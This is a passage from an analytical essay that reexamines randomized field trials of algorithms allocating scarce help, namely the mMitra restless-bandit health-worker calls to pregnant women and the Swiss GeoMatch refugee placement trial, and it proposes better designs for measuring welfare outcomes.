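In the same trial, the second comparison would probably detect an effect that the first would miss. If outcomes vary equally among selected and unselected women, comparing lists makes the estimate $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as precise, which is almost six times with $k = 18$ calls among $n = 639$ women. In simulations by Boehmer and colleagues, confidence intervals usually shrank by more than half, and by a factor of eight when calls were very scarce.

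A capacity limit also makes outcomes within an arm dependent, which violates an assumption of standard statistical tests, because whether one woman gets a call depends on how the others in her arm rank. Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*, point out that a trial therefore gives only one independent sample of each policy's performance, however many people take part. Boehmer and colleagues show how to compute confidence intervals that are valid in large samples despite this dependence. Their proofs cover a single round of allocation, and they checked the extension to weekly calls by simulation.

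If a woman can get more than one of the weekly calls, the two arms also become harder to compare, because her place on the second list depends on how she responded to the first call, which nobody in the control arm received. The later mMitra trials avoided this by allowing one call per woman. When the software selects a woman, neither she nor any other woman still eligible has had a call, so the lists in the two arms stay comparable.

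Mate, Wilder and colleagues propose a different way to reduce noise when comparing two policies that both make calls. If two women in different arms both rank too low to get a call in either arm, swapping them at the start would not have changed who got each call, so the recorded outcomes are also valid for the swapped trial. The method averages the results over all such swaps. It adds no bias and always reduces variance, and in their tests it cut the error by up to about 70%. Pooling all the women who got no call would be wrong, because the two policies leave different women without one.

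Comparing lists measures the effect of a call on the women the index selects. Testing whether the index selects the right women requires another arm with the same number of calls and a different selection rule.

### The engagement trials

In the first field trial of the mMitra system, Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups in April 2021. One group got calls chosen by the restless bandit, another got the same number of calls in order of enrolment ("round robin"), and the third got only calls that women requested themselves. ARMMAN made about 225 calls a week to each of the first two groups for seven weeks and reached about a fifth of each. The callers did not know which group a woman was in.

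The researchers counted "engagement drops" in woman-weeks. A woman who is engaged at the start and then misses all seven weeks counts as seven drops, while one who starts disengaged and returns for one week cancels one drop. The group without calls had 1,944 drops. The restless bandit prevented 622 of them, a reduction of 32.0% (p=0.044), and round robin prevented 101 (p=0.740). The restless bandit had 28.3% fewer drops than round robin (p=0.098), which the paper calls significant at the 10% level.

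These results depend heavily on the starting week. By chance, the restless bandit group began with 90 fewer engaged women than the group without calls. If engagement afterwards had been identical in both groups, this lower start alone would have produced 630 fewer drops over seven weeks. From the published figures, one can roughly estimate each group's total weeks of engagement, assuming the count of drops covers the seven weeks after the start.

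| Group | Engaged at the start | Drops over seven weeks | Implied weeks of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restless bandit | 3,571 | 1,322 | 23,675 |
| Round robin | 3,647 | 1,843 | 23,686 |
| No calls | 3,661 | 1,944 | 23,683 |

The totals are almost the same, but a group that starts lower usually stays somewhat lower, so the calls may have made up the difference. If half of the initial gap would have lasted without calls, the restless bandit added about 300 weeks of engagement, around half the reported number. Mate and colleagues adjusted for the details women gave at registration but do not list the starting state among those adjustments. Adjusting for it would give a more reliable estimate.

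They also report that 31.2% of the disengaged women whom the restless bandit phoned in week one were engaged by week seven, against 13.7% under round robin. Some of those women would have returned without a call, and the index may have picked more of them than round robin did. Comparing the women phoned with matching women in the group without calls would have shown how many would have returned anyway.

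The second trial compared the two ways of training the prediction model. Verma and colleagues split the women into three groups of 3,000 and checked that engagement was balanced across the groups at the start. Two groups each got 300 calls a week for six weeks. The third got no calls and had 1,765 drops in engagement. Compared with that group, decision-focused learning prevented 560 drops, or 0.31 extra weeks of engagement per call, and two-stage learning prevented 181, or 0.10 per call.

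With 1,800 calls for 3,000 women, help was far less scarce than in normal operation. Boehmer and colleagues explain that the researchers made so many calls because comparing whole arms has little statistical power when calls are few. Making more calls also lowers their average effect, since more of them go to women further down the list. Boehmer and colleagues' reanalysis, which compares lists, confirmed the trial's conclusions. These results are better evidence than the first trial's that the software can raise listening and that training it on the quality of the list helps.

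### From more listening to better health

Neither trial measured health. Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024) made the first attempt with a survey, reported in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health*. From a pool of 60,464 women who enrolled in the second half of 2022, they compared those selected for calls with their counterparts on the control list. Among women who later answered the survey, a call raised listening by 7.43 seconds per automated message over the next 12 messages, or about a minute and a half in total. The increase is small, but the 95% interval for the total, 46 to 133 seconds, excludes zero.

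The effect on health knowledge was much less certain. Among all the matched women who answered, the called group scored higher on 15 of 20 questions, but by small margins. The researchers then compared 218 called women who had moved up at least one quartile in listening, each with an uncalled woman who had been similar beforehand. Even in this group, the difference in total score had a p-value of 0.13.

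That narrower comparison is also biased in favour of the calls, because it includes a called woman only if her listening improved afterwards but sets no such condition for her partner. Some women start listening more because they have more free time or become more interested in their health, and they would probably know more even without a call. The researchers concluded that they needed a larger study with clearer questions.

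#### The main trial

*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports that study, which covered 34,453 women who registered in three monthly cohorts from October to December 2023. The team balanced the two groups on stage of pregnancy and past listening, and ARMMAN made the calls between February and April 2024. Interviewers surveyed the women between June and October without knowing which group each woman was in.

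| Stage | Policy arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the index | 4,495 | 4,495 |
| Answered the health worker's call | 3,469 | no call made |
| Of those remaining, gave birth after the calls | 1,496 | 1,901 |
| Answered the survey | 701 | 850 |

(The text also gives a total of about 12,000 calls, which doesn't fit these counts or the stated rate of about 300 a week.)

Listening rose by 3.6% among the called women and fell by 8.5% among their counterparts. To compare health, the researchers matched women across the two arms who were in the same cohort and had nearly the same Whittle index. Their main results use only the first two cohorts. The published standard errors imply that these comparisons include roughly 450 called and 490 uncalled women.

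| Survey item | Not called | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Took the recommended calcium in pregnancy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 0.993 |
| Took the recommended iron in pregnancy | 83.6% | 82.7% | 0.777 |
| Knew the baby's birth weight | 99.1% | 99.3% | 1.000 |

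The first three rows are the paper's key findings. It describes all three as statistically significant, but the gain for iron is not significant at the usual 5% level. For calcium, the standard errors give a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 12 percentage points, so the true gain could be negligible or large.

The pattern of gains makes some sense, because a call had much more room to change behaviour after the birth. Dasgupta and colleagues note that most women already take supplements during pregnancy, but few take them after birth, mainly because health workers don't advise them to.

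#### How much weight the results can bear

The paper's tables contain 22 survey items, and the more items researchers test, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a simple and strict remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0023 here. No item has a p-value that low. If the calls had no effect and the items were independent, two or more of the 22 would have p-values below 0.05 about 30% of the time.

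This correction would be too severe if the researchers had named postnatal calcium and iron as their main outcomes in advance. The threshold would then be 0.025, but the p-value for calcium would still be above it. Of the 22 items, 15 favoured the called women. That is consistent with a small benefit, though chance could produce it too.

Leaving out the third cohort weakens the evidence further, because that cohort had 12,582 of the 34,453 women. Dasgupta and colleagues found no significant difference in its health answers. They explain that these women listened more even without calls, and that important messages are repeated, so a little extra listening taught them less. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results. The team could test it by checking within every cohort whether calls help poor listeners more than good ones. A programme that calls women in every month also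 needs an estimate of the average effect across all months.

The two arms also had different inclusion rules. Women in the policy arm were included only if they answered the health worker's call, which 77% did, while the control list kept everyone. Women who answer such calls may be more careful about their health or have better access to a phone. Dasgupta and colleagues required an answer because the earlier survey had included women whom the callers never reached, which diluted the effect. Matching on the Whittle index doesn't correct this imbalance, because the index reflects how listening responds to calls and gives little information about whether a woman takes calcium.

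Even if calls did nothing, this bias would make the called group look better by 23% of the difference in calcium use between women who would answer and women who wouldn't. To produce the whole 6.2-point gap, that difference would have to be about 27 points, which seems too large, especially as everyone in the comparison had answered the survey call. But a difference of 10 points would account for over a third of the gap. It is safer to keep everyone on both lists in the analysis and then divide the effect by the share who answered.

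The birth-weight item has a different problem. Dasgupta and colleagues interpret it as a sign that mothers know their baby's weight, but the scoring counts only "2.5" (presumably kilograms) or "more than 2.5" as correct, so a mother who correctly remembers that her baby weighed 2.3 gets no credit. A separate question asked whether mothers knew the weight, and almost all mothers in both groups did.

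The item therefore measures whether the baby had a normal weight. If the calls caused that difference, it would matter far more than better recall. But the survey doesn't show how they could have caused it, since supplement use during pregnancy was no higher among the called women. Differences in who answered, or chance, are at least as likely to explain the result.

#### What the calls add to earlier evidence

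According to the preliminary study by Dasgupta and colleagues, an earlier randomised trial by Hegde and Doshi in 2016 found that mMitra's automated messages improved mothers' knowledge of infant care and their babies' birth weight. A 2020 study by Murthy and others, described in its title as "pseudo-randomized", also reported better knowledge and practices. These results make it more believable that listening helps, but they concern the effect of having the messages at all, and a service call adds only about 90 seconds of listening.

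If calcium use really rose by six points, some of the gain may have come from the conversation with the health worker, and listening would then fail Prentice's criterion. The women would be no worse off, but the best person to call would then be whoever gains most from the conversation, and a ranking by listening might not put her first.

No trial has tested how that ranking affects health. *Beyond Listenership* compared calls with no calls among women the index had selected. The same number of calls to women chosen at random, or by medical risk, might have improved health more. Dasgupta and colleagues left out such a comparison because earlier work had shown that decision-focused learning increases listening more than other methods do. That result supports the choice of algorithm for increasing listening, but it doesn't test whether listening is the right proxy for health when choosing whom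 to call.

### Refugee placement in Switzerland

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, September 2026) reports a trial that avoided the proxy. Switzerland assigns each refugee family or individual, called a case, to one of its 26 cantons. The trial tested GeoMatch, software that uses a model to predict the share of the next three years that a person would spend in work in each canton. GeoMatch then recommends placements that maximise predicted employment over all cases, within quotas for each canton and group of nationalities.

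Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly gave each case either GeoMatch's recommendation or a canton drawn at random from the places available, a draw similar to the existing procedure. Both kinds of recommendation appeared in the same format, and neither officials nor refugees knew which kind a case had received. Officials followed about 97% of the recommendations.

The researchers gave each arm its own identical set of quotas so that the two arms would not compete for scarce places in good cantons. This meant the algorithm could not do better by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs, so any gain had to come from matching people to cantons that suited them. Separate quotas also left a smaller pool of places to choose from, which probably made the gain smaller than it would be in full operation.

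The main analysis covers the first 2,000 cases with complete data. The outcome came from employer reports in a government register, and only about 2.5% of adults in each arm had left the register after three years. In mMitra's trial, fewer than a fifth of the selected women in either arm answered the survey.

| Outcome | Control arm | Effect (points) | 95% interval | p-value | In the advance plan |
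|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work over three years | 22.3% | +2.19 | 0.05 to 4.33 | 0.045 | Yes, as primary |
| Any work within three years | 60.9% | +2.26 | −1.61 to 6.13 | 0.253 | Yes |
| In work in month 36 | 47.7% | +5.17 | 1.10 to 9.25 | 0.013 | No |
| One job lasting at least six months | 40.2% | +5.57 | 1.50 to 9.64 | 0.007 | No |

The primary result, a gain of about a tenth, is barely statistically significant. Counted by individual instead of by case, the gain was 1.95 points (p = 0.063). The gain in jobs lasting six months is larger and more clearly significant, although its confidence interval is wider. This outcome matters to refugees, but the researchers had not specified it in advance. A related measure, the length of the longest job, rose by 15 days (p = 0.168). The result for six-month jobs is therefore a good reason to make stable employment a primary outcome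 next time.

The two arms had similar employment throughout the first year, but the gap then grew to over 5 points in month 36. A one-year trial would have found almost no effect, just as the six-week figures in Jordan showed little sign of the later benefit.

Most of the gain came from people placed in 2022 and 2023, for whom it was 3.9 points. The effect for 2020 and 2021 was indistinguishable from zero. Bansak and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, which changed the labour market after the model had learned from earlier years. They had warned of this problem in their plan but had not specified the comparison between periods. The model's ranking of cantons predicted employment better in the later period, which supports their explanation.

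#### Prediction, not sequential learning

GeoMatch makes repeated assignments using a prediction model. The researchers refitted the model roughly every three months with new records but kept the method, inputs and target the same. The software did not try out cantons to gather information about them, and it did not use early employment as a substitute for the three-year outcome. The first people placed in the trial completed their three years in early 2023, so about three quarters of the recommendations came before the trial had produced any complete outcomes.

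GeoMatch does some planning over time, because each case is placed before the next one arrives. It simulates future arrivals and recommends the canton that least disrupts the places they are likely to need, much as the job-training planner holds places back. The trial is therefore good evidence for allocating scarce places by predicting a late outcome, but it provides no evidence on bandits that explore or policies that act on the same person repeatedly.

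The reward was also close to the welfare outcome, though narrower. The register does not record wages, and the Swiss procedure mostly ignores where refugees want to live. A refugee could work more months under the policy and still be unhappy with the placement.

The trial also shows how much an estimate from past records can differ from the result in the field. An earlier study of Swiss records had predicted that optimised placement would raise third-year employment by 11 percentage points, from 15% to 26%. The nearest measure in the trial rose by 4.6 points. Different rules probably explain much of the gap, since the earlier study had no nationality quotas and assigned a whole year's arrivals at once. Bansak and colleagues applied the same kind of prediction to the placements actually made in 2022 and 2023 and got a predicted gain of 3.0 points, reasonably close to the 3.9 they observed.

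### Planning a trial of welfare

For a programme like mMitra, the next trial needs at least three arms: calls to women chosen by the current index, the same number of calls to eligible women chosen at random, and no calls. In the arm without calls, the software should still list the women each method would have chosen, so that the women called in the other arms can be compared with them. If managers are considering an index based on medical risk, it needs an arm too.

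The researchers should name one primary outcome before the first call, such as taking calcium three months after the birth. If clinic or pharmacy records exist, they would be better than answers on the phone, because women who have just had advice about calcium may be more inclined to say they take it. The researchers should also record listening. If calling women at random raises listening less than calling those chosen by the index, but improves health just as much, then listening is a poor guide to whom to call.

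The analysis should include every woman on each list, whether or not she answered the health worker. Interviewers should make an extra effort to reach a random sample of the women who don't respond to the survey, to find out how they differ from those who do. A woman who loses her pregnancy should stay in the analysis, with the loss counted as an outcome.

Detecting a rise from 24.4% to 30.6% with 80% probability takes about 810 completed interviews in each group. Estimates that only just reach significance tend to be too high, so it is wiser to plan for half that effect, which takes about 3,100 interviews per group. In *Beyond Listenership*, 850 interviews were completed from 4,495 selected women. At that rate, each group would need over 16,000 selected women, or about a year of calls at 330 a week. Selecting only women who are still pregnant would reduce this to about 7,000 per group. Comparing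 the index with random calls would take even more women, because the difference between two ways of choosing whom to call will probably be smaller than the difference between calls and no calls.

Follow-up has to last until the outcome can be measured, which here means three months after the last birth. A second survey at about one year would show whether the habit lasted. An employment programme should follow people for three years if it can get register data, and should not expand or abandon a policy based on the first year's figures alone.

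Researchers should decide when a trial will stop before it starts, by fixing the number of outcomes, the closing date and the cohorts, as the Swiss team did with its 2,000 cases. In *Beyond Listenership*, the differences became clearer over the weeks, and the key results run to week seven. The second cohort ended that week, so dropping the third had the same effect as stopping the trial when the results looked best. Even checks planned in good faith can raise the false positive rate. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives a false positive about 14% of the time.

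An independent group can check the health data at a few planned dates, using a much stricter threshold than the final analysis, and end the trial early if the calls are doing harm. A rise in listening is no reason to stop, since the trial is meant to measure how that rise affects health. If health improves as much among women called at random as among those chosen by the index, the programme can keep making the calls and drop the index.
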